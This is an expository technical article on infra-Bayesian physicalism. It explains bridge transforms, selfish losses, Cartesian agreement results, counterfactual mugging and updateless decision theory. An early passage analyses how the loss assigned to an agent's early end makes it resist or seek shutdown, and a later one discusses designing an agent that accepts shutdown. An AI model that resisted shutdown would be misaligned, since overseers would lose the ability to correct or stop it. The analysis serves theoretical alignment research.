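The second rule subtracts 0.6 from the loss for a red room and 0.3 for a green one. Kosoy said that she and Appel used a minimum instead of a sum because it seemed less extreme. The 2025 revision says that the monotonicity requirement had limited the original work to agents that care only about their best-off copy. This overstates the limitation, since a sum was also possible.

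With the conservative bridge transform, the revision allows any of these rules. It also allows the loss for "neither" to be 0.5, so that the agent would rather not exist than see only a green room. Under the original transform, this preference is useless because even if the agent switches off its machine, it can't rule out that the universe runs it on a green room and nothing else. Its worst-case loss is therefore 0.7, no better than if it saw only a green room. Under the conservative transform, it can have a hypothesis on which switching off its machine ensures that neither experience occurs, which gives a loss of 0.5.

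The revision doesn't replace Definition 3.1 with a new selfish loss, so someone designing a selfish agent now has to decide how much loss to assign to an early end. The agent will resist shutdown if that loss is too high and seek shutdown if it is too low.

### Caring about an unobserved state

Kosoy and Appel also define losses that depend less on the agent's histories. Their Definition 3.2 concerns a state that the agent may not be able to see. It uses a set of states S, a set B of "nature's actions", and a rule E that gives the observation each state produces. A transition program T takes a state, the agent's action and nature's action, and outputs the next state. T is part of what the agent means by a state, so it isn't a claim about the laws of physics.

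A history in this setting records the agent's actions, nature's actions, the observations and the states. It is *admissible* if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent's actions and observations in it form an experienced history.
2. Every recorded observation is the one that E gives for the recorded state.
3. Whenever the history goes from state s to state s′ after the agent's action a and nature's action b, T^y′(s, a, b) = s′ for every y′ in α.

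The loss then has the same form as before, with admissible histories in place of experienced ones. The universe must run G on the relevant histories and T on the relevant states.

Suppose a robot looks after a plant behind a closed door and only ever sees the door. The plant is healthy or wilted, the robot waters it or waits, and nature provides sun or cloud. According to T, a healthy plant wilts only if the robot waits and the sun shines, and a wilted plant never recovers. The robot acts three times, and the history records the plant's state after each of the first two actions, so it contains one transition, which depends on the second action. The loss is 0 if the last recorded state is healthy and 1 if it is wilted.

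| Does the universe run G throughout? | G's second action | Transition that the universe runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Water | Healthy, water, sun → healthy | 0 |
| Yes | Wait | Healthy, wait, cloud → healthy | 0 |
| Yes | Wait | Healthy, wait, sun → wilted | 1 |
| Yes | Water | None | 1 |
| No, never | None realized | Healthy, water, sun → healthy | 1 |

Whenever the universe runs G, the robot sees the same closed door, so no loss based on its observations alone could distinguish a healthy plant from a wilted one. In the fourth row, nothing in the universe behaves like the plant, so no admissible history reaches the second state, and the worst continuation applies.

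The last row shows that this loss is still partly selfish. The universe contains a healthy plant but doesn't run G, so there is no admissible history. If the robot is destroyed early, the plant's later health can't lower the loss either. G remains an argument of the loss because the first condition refers to experienced histories. Two robots with different code would therefore have different losses, even if both used the same definition of a healthy plant.

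Kosoy and Appel mention a version in which T takes only the state and nature's action as inputs, so what the agent cares about no longer explicitly includes the agent itself. G then affects the plant only through how the agent's beliefs connect G's outputs to the runs of T.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Definition 3.3 removes the agent's code from the loss. Kosoy and Appel's example is an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five black squares that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

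The loss L now applies to complete histories of an infinite grid. The definition replaces the experienced history with a finite piece of a grid's history, which is a set of squares at particular times with their colours. A piece is admissible if it includes every earlier square that could have affected a square in it, and if the program for the rules gives the recorded colours in every member of α. A square's colour depends on a three-by-three block one step earlier, so an admissible piece that includes a square at step 4 must contain at least 1 + 9 + 25 + 49 + 81 = 165 squares. The physicalized loss is again a minimum of maximums. The maximum is over all ways to fill in the rest of the grid's history, and the minimum is over all admissible pieces.

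Let the loss be 0 if there is a glider at step 4 and 1 otherwise. The agent can press a button that makes a computer run the game from a glider, and nothing else runs the game. If G outputs "press", the computer's state depends on the outputs of the rules along the glider's path. The piece that contains the path is admissible, and the loss is 0. If G outputs "wait", the loss is 1. Drawing a glider at step 0 wouldn't be enough. Any starting pattern is admissible without computation, but the worst way to fill in the later steps contains no glider. (The maximum even includes histories that break the rules.)

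G matters only because its output determines whether the computer runs the game. If another program pressed the button, or if someone destroyed the agent right afterwards, the loss would still be 0. Such an agent has a reason to preserve itself only while it can affect gliders. Under the 2021 theory, the worst outcome for it is the destruction of everything it values, not its own destruction.

The glider loss may be too easy to satisfy. There are 2^9 = 512 possible three-by-three blocks, and the rules give a colour for each. Someone who knows the 512 outputs can work out any number of further steps from any starting pattern. Suppose the agent's hypothesis includes this relation between the outputs and the later steps, and the universe contains a table someone made by calculating all 512 outputs. Every member of α then agrees on the table, and therefore on the later steps of every pattern.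 By the definition, this universe runs every finite piece of the Game of Life, including the glider's path, although nobody has simulated a glider. A selfish loss has no such general shortcut, because what G does on one history need not follow from what it does on others.

Kosoy and Appel expect the same method to work for an agent that wants diamonds, with a theory of physics in place of the rules of the game. A classical and a quantum definition of diamond might agree in our universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They leave open how to treat a theory of physics that involves chance.

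They think human preferences are not very different from a preference for diamonds, since most of what we value depends on people and their interactions, and our brains contain an implicit theory of these. Kosoy told Filan that an agent could treat a society as one computation and want the universe to run some kinds of society rather than others. The agent's code would then affect the loss only by influencing that society or by being one of the people in it.

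## Agreement with ordinary agents, and disagreement when the agent is simulated

A theory that replaces the Cartesian picture should still give the usual answers where that picture is accurate. A chess program that receives and sends back moves, for example, does have a boundary. A physicalist agent that believes it is in the same position should rank its policies as an ordinary agent would. Kosoy and Appel treat this as an important test of their theory, and prove that the two kinds of agent agree in two broad classes of problem. They disagree when somebody runs the agent's code on a history that didn't happen.

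### Translating a Cartesian problem

A *law* W takes a policy and returns beliefs about the destiny that will follow. These beliefs form an ultradistribution, so they may leave some probabilities unspecified. If L assigns a loss to each destiny, the Cartesian loss of a policy π is W(π; L), the largest expected value of L under W(π).

To translate the law, Kosoy and Appel let the programs in R be the evaluations of G on each history, with the agent's actions as outputs. A computational universe y then specifies what G does on every history and nothing else, so Γ is the set of policies. They let Φ be the set of destinies, which makes the physical state simply a record of what the agent did and saw. The physicalist hypothesis is

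Θ_W = ⊤_Γ ⋉ W.

Here ⊤_Γ is complete Knightian uncertainty about which policy G computes, and W supplies the beliefs about the destiny that go with each policy.

In a *causal* law, the environment responds only to actions the agent has taken. Take the agent that raises a hand, sees a red or green room and raises a hand again, and suppose the first hand affects the colour as follows (the numbers are invented):

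| First hand | Probability of red | Probability of green |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.7 |

We can turn this table into one list of weights for the eight destinies. "Left, red, left" and "left, red, right" both get 0.8, because the second hand can't affect a colour the agent has already seen. The eight weights add up to 4, but each policy can produce only two of the destinies, and the weights of those two always add up to 1. Changing the policy changes which destinies are possible, but not their weights. Kosoy and Appel use this property to define causality. A causal environment is a single list of weights that applies to every policy, with each policy producing only the destinies that match its actions. A causal law is built from a set of such environments.

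If a red room has a loss of 0.9 and a green room a loss of 0.1, a policy that starts with the left hand has a Cartesian loss of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A policy that starts with the right hand has a Cartesian loss of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

### Why the two losses agree

Corollary 4.3 says that for every causal law W and every policy π,

(Br(Θ_W) ∩ ⊤_C)(L_phys) = W(π; L), where C = C^π_fair.

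The left side is the physicalist loss of π, computed with the fair counterfactual and the physicalized loss, which is the loss of the best-off copy. The right side is the ordinary Cartesian loss. The corollary also requires that what the agent expects its computer to report is consistent with its policy.

The proof in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) depends on working out α for each destiny. Suppose the destiny is "left, red, right". The physical state records only this destiny, so it is the same for every policy that would have produced that destiny. The largest possible α is therefore the set of all policies that raise the left hand first and the right hand after "left, red". The agent has 32 policies, and fixing two of the five answers leaves 8.

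These 8 policies agree on the empty history and on "left, red", so the evaluations of G on those two histories are realized. On "left, green", four of them raise the left hand and four raise the right, so that evaluation isn't realized. The same is true of "right, red" and "right, green", which also contain a first action that G didn't take. The realized evaluations are exactly those along the destiny that occurs.

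This holds for any destiny d. If a history departs from d at an observation, α contains policies that respond differently to that history, because nothing in d depends on the response. If a history departs from d at an action, every policy in α contradicts the action recorded in the history. The experienced histories are therefore the beginnings of d, including d itself. The physicalized loss is the lowest worst-case loss among them, which is L(d) because extending a history never raises its worst-case loss.

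The bridge transform also allows smaller sets α, on which the universe runs more of G. These sets can't raise the worst-case loss, because running more of G only adds experienced histories, which can lower the loss, and real memories, on which G must then agree with π.

The last step is to check that supposing π gives each destiny the right probability. If G computes π, the destinies have the probabilities in W(π), so the physicalist loss is at least W(π; L). G could also compute a different policy that agrees with π on all the real memories. Any destiny this policy produces is one that π would also have produced, and a causal environment gives that destiny the same weight under both policies. This policy therefore can't give a higher loss than π, so the physicalist loss equals W(π; L).

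In the example, the physicalist agent also gets 0.74 for starting with the left hand and 0.34 for starting with the right. The two agents also agree when the prior covers several causal laws, because the physicalist agent evaluates each hypothesis separately before averaging.

It also holds under the conservative bridge transform of 2025. Kosoy proves that the quantity whose worst case the agent computes never decreases as α grows. Its maximum therefore occurs at the maximal members of the original transform, which the conservative transform keeps.

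The fair definition must pass the test set by the corollary, but the test is less helpful for choosing between the two counterfactuals because the naive definition passes it too. Under the naive definition, G must compute π everywhere, so the destinies have the probabilities in W(π) and each destiny d has loss L(d). The result is again W(π; L).

### Agents with a computer

Under Corollary 4.3, the agent can't learn much from a computer. Suppose the agent has seen a red room and could then use its computer to find out what G does on "left, green". The result would be an observation that depends on what the policy does in a history that didn't happen, which no causal law allows. The computer can therefore run G only on histories the agent has been through. The set Γ in the translation also contains no other programs, such as the primality test P.

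Kosoy and Appel therefore extend the translation to *Turing laws*, in which the agent has a joint belief about its destiny and the outputs of other programs. Γ becomes Γ₁ × A^H, where each member z of Γ₁ gives the outputs of the programs that don't involve the agent, and A^H is the set of policies. If P is the only other program, the agent with 32 policies has 2 × 32 = 64 computational universes.

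The extension relies on an assumption of "no entanglement" between G and the programs in Γ₁. Beliefs about their outputs must not depend on which policy G computes. For a single environment, with a weight ϖ(d, z) for each destiny and each z, Kosoy and Appel impose the condition

Σ_z max_π Σ_{d possible under π} ϖ(d, z) ≤ 1.

For each z, we take its highest probability across all policies, and then add up these probabilities. If P outputs 1 with probability 0.6 under every policy, the sum is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the condition holds. If the probability is 0.6 under one policy and 0.7 under another, the highest probabilities are 0.7 for output 1 and 0.4 for output 0. Their sum is 1.1, so the condition fails.

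A program S that works out what G does on "left, green" violates the condition completely. S outputs "left" with certainty under some policies and "right" with certainty under others, so the sum is 2.

When the condition holds, the environment splits into two parts, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the resulting hypothesis is the same however one makes the split. One part is a belief about z that doesn't depend on the policy. The other gives an ordinary causal environment for each z, so the colour of the room may depend on P's output as well as on the agent's hand. The agent may also run P and act on the answer. The only restriction is that the range of policies open to the agent can't depend on P.

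When Γ contains other programs, the law no longer determines exactly what the universe runs. For "left, red, right" with P outputting 1, α might contain the 8 policies from before, each paired with output 1, in which case P is realized. Or α might contain all 16 pairings of those policies with the two possible outputs, in which case nothing depends on P. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always lies between two such extremes, one where every program in Γ₁ is realized and one where none is. The same policies appear in α at both extremes, and the physicalized loss depends only on that set of policies when the computer's reports are correct. The physicalist loss therefore equals the Cartesian loss again (Corollary 4.5).

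The assumption is a substantial restriction, because a general-purpose computer can run G like any other program. A physicalist agent counts simulations of itself among its own lives, as in the example of the simulated warm bath, while a Cartesian agent would treat them as output on a screen. The two agents disagree in such cases because of the theory's account of what the agent is, and no proof could remove the disagreement without changing that account or the loss.

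Both corollaries concern an agent that already holds the translated hypothesis, and they don't imply that a physicalist agent would give it much weight. The translation has to connect the agent's own code to its destinies, so describing Θ_W requires the text of G. Kosoy and Appel point out that an agent that is highly intelligent by their measure has long source code, so a prior that favours simplicity would make Cartesian dualism improbable from the start. This mirrors AIXI's difficulty in learning physicalism.

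They suggest measuring a hypothesis's complexity relative to the agent's source code, so that the text of G no longer adds to it. For selfish agents, such a prior might make dualism and physicalism roughly equivalent and let algorithms designed for Cartesian agents carry out physicalist reasoning. The definition would refer to the agent that uses it, but they think quining could handle this. They haven't worked out the idea.

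### A predictor that runs the agent's code

In a *pseudocausal* law, what happens may also depend on what the policy would do in other histories. Roughly, though, the environment can't respond to the policy's behaviour in a situation that has no chance of arising. Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents can handle such laws, but Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the translation no longer gives the same losses. They describe the failure only in general terms, so the example here is constructed. It is related to counterfactual mugging, a standard puzzle in arguments for updateless decision theory.

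Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent sees this and either pays, for a loss of 3, or refuses, for a loss of 1. If it lands tails, a predictor runs G on the heads history. The agent then sees a reward (a loss of 0) if G pays there, or a punishment (a loss of 10) if G refuses. (The formalism also has the agent act before it sees the coin. We can suppose that this action is recorded but affects nothing.) The law is pseudocausal, because what happens after tails depends on what the policy does after heads, and heads has a probability of ½.

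The Cartesian loss is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 for paying and ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5 for refusing, so a Cartesian agent that selects a whole policy will pay.

For the physicalist agent, we need α. Kosoy's result about the bridge transform still applies, because it requires only that each policy select from a fixed list of weights, by any rule. If the coin lands heads and the agent refuses, α contains the policies that refuse on heads. The only completed life is "heads, refuse", and its loss is 1.

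If the coin lands tails and the agent sees the punishment, α again contains only policies that refuse on heads, since the other policies would have led to a reward. The evaluation of G on the heads history is therefore realized. By Definition 1.5, the heads history is also a real memory, because the only action it records is the opening one, which G did take, and the definition doesn't require the coin to have landed heads. So "heads, refuse" is an experienced history by Definition 3.1, with a loss of 1. The universe also runs the life of the agent that sees the punishment, with a loss of 10. The physicalized loss is the lower of the two, which is 1.

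| Policy | Coin | Lives that the universe runs, with their losses | Cartesian loss | Physicalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Heads | Pays (3) | 3 | 3 |
| Pay | Tails | Simulated payer (3), rewarded agent (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Heads | Refuses (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | Tails | Simulated refuser (1), punished agent (10) | 10 | 1 |

The average physicalized loss is 1.5 for paying and ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 for refusing, so the selfish physicalist refuses. If the punishment carried a loss of a million instead of 10, the Cartesian loss of refusing would be 500,000.5, but the physicalist loss would still be 1 and the agent would still refuse.

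Both agents' choices depend on the probability of heads, p. The physicalist's loss is 3p for paying and 1 for refusing, so it pays when p is below 1/3. The Cartesian agent's loss is 3p for paying and p + 10(1 − p) for refusing, so it pays when p is below 5/6. When p is between 1/3 and 5/6, the Cartesian agent pays and the physicalist refuses.

The result also does not depend on how the predictor works. It might run G step by step or prove a theorem about the program's text. As long as the reward or punishment depends on G's answer to heads, that answer is realized, and the simulated agent in the table exists according to the theory.

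Using the naive counterfactual instead of the fair one wouldn't change the result here either. Every history in the example contains only the opening action, so once G takes that action, the fair definition imposes the policy on all of them. The disagreement comes from the loss, which counts the simulated life and then ignores whichever life is worse.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* allows a selfish agent to weigh its copies in other ways, and it is natural to ask whether a different rule would restore agreement. In this example, two other rules do lead the agent to pay:

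| Rule for several copies | Loss of paying | Loss of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average of the copies | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Worst-off copy | 3 | 5.5 |
| Cartesian loss, for comparison | 1.5 | 5.5 |

But none of the three gives both Cartesian losses, and changing the numbers can bring the disagreement back. Suppose paying has a loss of 8 instead of 3. The Cartesian agent still pays, because ½ × 8 = 4 is less than 5.5. Under the average rule, paying has a loss of ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6, compared with 3.25 for refusing. Under the worst-off rule, paying has a loss of 8, compared with 5.5 for refusing. Agents using either rule refuse, because the simulated payment adds to their loss even when the coin lands tails. To match the Cartesian agent in general, the loss would have to exclude the simulated copy.

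### If the simulation stops early

Kosoy and Appel propose two ways of doing that, one of which uses the monotonicity principle of the 2021 theory. If the predictor stops its simulations, the simulated copies have incomplete lives, and each incomplete life has the loss of its worst continuation. These copies would then not be the best off, so they would no longer affect the loss.

This could not happen in the coin example, because the simulated life was complete as soon as the agent answered. Suppose instead that an agent that sees heads has one more choice after it pays or refuses. A careful choice leaves the loss at 3 or 1, and a careless one raises it to 10. The predictor responds only to whether G pays.

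On heads, the real agent chooses carefully, and its loss is 3 if it pays and 1 if it refuses, as before. On tails, nothing depends on what G would do at the later step, so α contains both policies that are careful there and policies that are careless. The history "heads, refuse" is still experienced, but its worst continuation has a loss of 10. The punished agent's loss is also 10, so the lower of the two is 10. Refusing now has a loss of ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5. For an agent that pays, the simulated copy also counts as 10, but the rewarded agent has a loss of 0, so the total remains 1.5. The physicalist's losses again match the Cartesian ones, and it pays.

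This works because the later step can go badly enough. Let w be the loss of the worst life that begins with refusing on heads. If w is 10 or less, the physicalist's loss for refusing is ½ × 1 + ½ × w. At w = 5 this is 3, which is less than the Cartesian loss of 5.5 but still enough to make the agent pay. If w is below 2, the agent refuses. The physicalist and Cartesian losses are equal only if w is at least 10, which is as bad as the punishment.

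The repair also depends on where the predictor stops simulating the agent. If the predictor's response depends on the later choice too, that choice is also realized. The simulated refuser then completes a careful life with a loss of 1, and the full disagreement returns. So the repair works when the predictor's response depends on only one decision, but fails when the predictor follows the agent's simulated life to the end. Kosoy and Appel propose it only for "certain pseudocausal laws", without specifying which.

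The 2025 revision makes the repair less secure because designers no longer have to follow the monotonicity principle. A designer who wants an agent that accepts shutdown might give an interrupted life a moderate loss. If "heads, refuse" followed by nothing had a loss of 1.5, refusing would have a total loss of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.25 under the best-off rule, and the agent would go back to refusing.

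### Counting only copies in the base reality

Kosoy and Appel also propose a loss that isn't selfish and counts only the copies in "baseline reality", outside any simulation. They expect such a loss to avoid the disagreement but don't construct one. The difficulty, as with false observations, is that y and α don't mark any run of G as the original.

Their loss for unobserved states might fix this, because it requires the universe to run the transition program T as well as G. Suppose T includes the toss, so it maps a coin in someone's hand to a coin lying heads or tails. If the coin lands tails and the predictor runs only G, nothing in the universe runs the transition to heads. The life "heads, refuse" then doesn't count, but the punished agent's loss of 10 does, so the two policies have their Cartesian losses of 1.5 and 5.5.

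A predictor that also simulated the toss, to show G a convincing coin, would defeat this version. The universe would then run T on the transition to heads, and the simulated refuser would count again. T could describe the world in more detail than any simulator is likely to reproduce, but a perfect simulation of the surroundings would still pass as base reality.

Kosoy and Appel also ask how the limit on pseudocausal laws is related to the fairness of their counterfactual. Both restrict how much the histories an agent doesn't live through count in judging its policy. The limit on the law concerns whether a history has any chance of occurring, while the fair counterfactual concerns the actions and computer reports recorded in it. The heads history meets both conditions even when the coin lands tails.

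In 2021, Kosoy and Appel wrote that they had "already more or less formalized" the extension to pseudocausal laws. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has no theorem about pseudocausal laws, and no one appears to have proved either repair since.

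## Comparison with policy selection in updateless decision theory

Kosoy and Appel's agent uses its prior to compare whole policies and follows the best one. This is also the central idea of updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of discussions on the forum LessWrong in 2009. UDT is closely related to infra-Bayesian physicalism because a UDT agent knows its own source code and reasons about worlds that contain it.

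### Counterfactual mugging

The standard argument for UDT uses a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a being that predicts people's decisions and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

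At that point, paying costs $100 and brings you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected gain of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing had an expected gain of zero. Nesov rules out the easy justifications for paying. You had no chance to sign a contract before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic, so paying would help at most a negligible fraction of your versions in other branches of a quantum universe.

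LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that the two most common decision theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory (which judges an action by what it would be evidence for), are inconsistent here. Agents following either theory refuse when Omega asks, but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Such an AI has an incentive to rewrite itself before the toss, which is risky. UDT removes this incentive by having the agent follow the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, even after it has seen the coin.

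### Dai's agent and its world programs

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, considers the choice from the point of view of a program S. S has access to its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The first consequence of returning Y is mathematical, since any program that calls S on X will receive Y. Dai then treats the physical universe as another program that contains S, so physical consequences are a special case of mathematical ones.

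S comes with a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function over their execution histories, which record how the programs run. For each possible output, a "mathematical intuition" assigns probabilities to these histories, and S returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai doesn't specify how this intuition works or how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

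Dai writes the mugging as a short world program in which the agent starts with $100. With heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's version, the program calls S after tails and subtracts $100 if S pays. After heads, it calls Omega's prediction routine and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S would pay. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S in fact pays, and q′ the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. The expected balances are:

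- Paying: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q
- Refusing: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q′) = 100 + 5,000q′

With a perfect predictor, q = 1 and q′ = 0, so the balances are $5,050 and $100. S should pay whenever q exceeds q′ by more than 0.01, so even a very poor predictor is enough.

S never updates its probabilities on the result of the toss, but its outputs can still depend on what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, S predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. The best policy gives red a probability equal to the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 on the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball. A Bayesian would reach the same probabilities by updating, but S outputs them because the policy that does so has the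 best average score. In Dai's sample run the total score is about −7.98, which is the logarithm of 1/252, because there are 252 equally likely orders of the colours.

### Choosing the whole input-output map

In this first version, S considers only its output on the input it has received. Dai found a problem with this in February 2010. In Dai's example, Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. Both get $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

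When S receives "1", it has to estimate what returning A would imply about its output on "2". If it assumes that the outputs match, both options seem to earn nothing. If it assumes that they differ, both options seem to earn $10, so it may as well return A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so neither earns anything.

Dai's correction was to have S compare complete maps from inputs to outputs before considering its own input. There are four such maps here, and the two that give different answers to "1" and "2" earn $10 for each copy. S picks one of these two by a fixed rule and then looks up the output for its own input. Both copies carry out the same search, so they pick the same map, which gives them different answers because their inputs differ.

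McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the corrected theory. For an input-output map f,

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E).

E is a possible combination of execution histories, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E if S implements f. S searches once for the map f* with the highest value, then returns f*(X) for any input X.

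Kosoy and Appel's agent also needs whole policies because it judges each choice by its worst case. Suppose it imposed only the action A on the history "saw 1" and left its answer to "saw 2" open. In the worst case, the other copy would also choose A. If the agent considered B instead, the other copy would choose B in the worst case. Both actions would appear to earn nothing, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Imposing a policy on both histories removes this uncertainty, so the agent can choose a policy that earns each copy the $10.

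### The parts side by side

| Part | Dai's theory | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Program S, with input X and output Y | Program G, with a history as input and an action as output |
| Worlds | World programs P₁, P₂, … | Physicalist hypotheses Θ |
| How the agent finds itself | It looks for calls to S | Bridge transform |
| Goals | Utility over execution histories | Loss over pairs (y, α) |
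| What the agent supposes | S implements the map f | The pair (y, α) lies in C^π |
| Uncertainty about consequences | Probabilities from mathematical intuition | Worst case under each hypothesis, averaged by the prior |

Physicalism adds most to Dai's picture in the third row. A program for the laws of physics would calculate the behaviour of particles or fields, some of which might form a computer running S, but it wouldn't contain a line that calls S. Dai allows for this by describing the universe more generally as a mathematical object with S embedded in it, but gives no test for whether S is embedded. The bridge transform provides one. It also covers two cases Dai mentions, in which the world contains a different program with the same outputs as S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. The physical world then depends on all or part of the agent's output, however the program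 it contains is written.

Dai's utility function is more general in one respect, because it applies to all the world programs together. It can express a preference such as "at least one of P₁ and P₂ should contain life", which is satisfied equally well by life in one or in both. Kosoy and Appel's agent evaluates each hypothesis separately and then averages. If it gives two hypotheses equal weight and has a loss of 1 for a lifeless universe, its expected loss is ½ when it brings life to the universe under only one of them and 0 when it does so under both. Dai notes that if preferences about different programs are independent, a probability distribution over programs and a utility function for each can represent them. This special case has the same form as Kosoy and Appel's average.

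Writing Dai's mugging in physicalist terms shows how far the theories agree. Let R contain the program for G's answer after tails, Omega's prediction routine, and programs that return the final balance after each result of the toss. The loss is 10,100 minus the average of the two balances. The loss depends only on y, so it doesn't matter which programs the physical world runs. Suppose the agent gives weight w to a hypothesis on which Omega's prediction always matches G's answer, and 1 − w to one on which the two are unrelated. In the unrelated case, the worst possibility is that Omega predicts refusal.

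| Naive counterfactual | Average balance if the prediction matches | Worst average balance if unrelated | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,050 | 50 | 50 + 5,000w |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent pays if w is greater than 0.01, the same threshold as before. So with the naive counterfactual, Kosoy and Appel's formalism can express this part of UDT.

The fair counterfactual gives a different result if nothing physical depends on G. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent has to act before it can see the coin. If the universe never runs G on the empty history, "acted, saw tails" doesn't count as a real memory, so the counterfactual never imposes the policy's answer to it. Paying and refusing then have the same loss. Dai, in contrast, proposes as a default that the agent should have preferences over all mathematical structures, since we can't exclude Max Tegmark's hypothesis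 that they all exist physically. Dai's agent would try to steer any mathematics that depends on its output, while an agent using fair counterfactuals does so only through histories that count as real memories.

### Why ranking policies takes more than an observed reward

A reward is a number that an agent receives along the history it observes. In the mugging, the coin lands tails in that history, and the agent gets −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. No future reward makes up the difference. The reason to pay is that Omega's prediction of the agent's answer affects the payoff in a history the agent will never see. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the decision logically affects both the heads universe and the tails universe. To rank policies, the agent has to count everything that its program's output affects.

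In the mugging, an agent with ordinary rewards can do this too. It can calculate each policy's expected reward from its prior, which includes both results of the toss, and obtain $4,950 for paying. Cartesian infra-Bayesian agents choose policies this way, and their pseudocausal laws allow for Omega's prediction. An agent that refuses to pay errs by updating on the toss, and it would make the same mistake with a loss defined on computations.

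Physicalism helps when a policy has effects that no version of the agent observes. Suppose that after heads, Omega gives the $10,000 to a hospital and the agent never hears about it. The expected observed reward is now ½ × (−$100) + ½ × 0 = −$50 for paying and zero for refusing, so an agent that maximizes observed reward refuses, even if it selects its policy from its prior. If it values the patients' treatment as much as it would value having the money, refusing is the wrong policy by its own values. A physicalist loss can depend on programs that describe the patients, so the expected gain from paying is $4,950 again. UDT has the same advantage over observed rewards, because Dai's utility function applies to the whole run of a world program.

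A second difference concerns copies that exist at the same time. A Cartesian destiny is a single sequence of observations, so a law for Dai's two-copy problem must include a probability of being copy 1. This probability can determine the choice. Suppose one policy gives $12 to copy 1 and nothing to copy 2, and another gives $5 to each. An agent that maximizes its own expected reward prefers the first policy if its probability of being copy 1 is above 5/12. A physicalist agent doesn't need such a probability, because the universe runs both copies under either policy. It does need a rule for combining their losses, so physicalism moves the problem from the agent's beliefs to its values, where it is at least explicit. In this example, the best-off rule favours the first policy and the worst-off rule favours the second.

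### Supposing something that is logically impossible

G has only one actual output on each history, so all but one of the actions it considers are logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant call the supposition that an agent takes such an action a counterlogical, and they show that reasoning from counterlogicals can go badly wrong. In their example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

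With enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. If it could prove the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a false condition implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the agent can prove the statement itself. It then takes the $5 because it has proved that it gets $0 if it takes the $10.

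Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids this trap because its hypothesis leaves G's output open. The hypothesis contains one computational universe where G takes $5 and gets $5, and another where G takes $10 and gets $10. To suppose that G takes $10, the agent keeps only the second. It doesn't derive the action's consequences from a false statement, so it needs no general theory of what follows from a mathematical falsehood.

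A bad hypothesis can still mislead the agent in infra-Bayesian physicalism. An action that the hypothesis wrongly rules out has zero loss, so the agent is drawn to it, and taking it refutes the hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant warn of the opposite problem, where a false counterfactual can make a good action look bad, so the agent never tries it and never discovers the error.

Knightian uncertainty gives the agent no information about how its output is related to the outputs of other programs. In the mugging, the agent must know whether Omega's prediction routine returns the same answer as G. Dai leaves this to mathematical intuition, while Kosoy and Appel leave it to the prior, as the weight w. Their 2021 formalism specifies what a belief about such a relation is and how to use it, which Dai's theory doesn't do in any detail. But the 2021 formalism has no worked-out prior, so it's still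 an open question which logical relations an agent should expect.

The worst-case rule can also change the decision. In a variant of the mugging, Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin, asking for $100 if the digit is odd and paying $10,000 if it is even. A UDT agent that gives each parity a probability of ½ pays, as before. An agent whose hypothesis leaves the digit completely open has a worst case of −$100 if it pays and $0 if it refuses, so it refuses. If the hypothesis says that the probability of an even digit is at least r, paying has a worst-case gain of 10,000r − 100(1 − r), so the agent pays when r is above 1/101.

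### Whether physicalist agents use functional decision theory

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the 2025 revision, states that physicalist agents "use functional decision theory". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who presented this theory in 2017, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places, including inside a predictor. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best result if every computation of the function returned it. In their main text, agents compare single actions, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which agents compare whole policies, as in Dai's correction.

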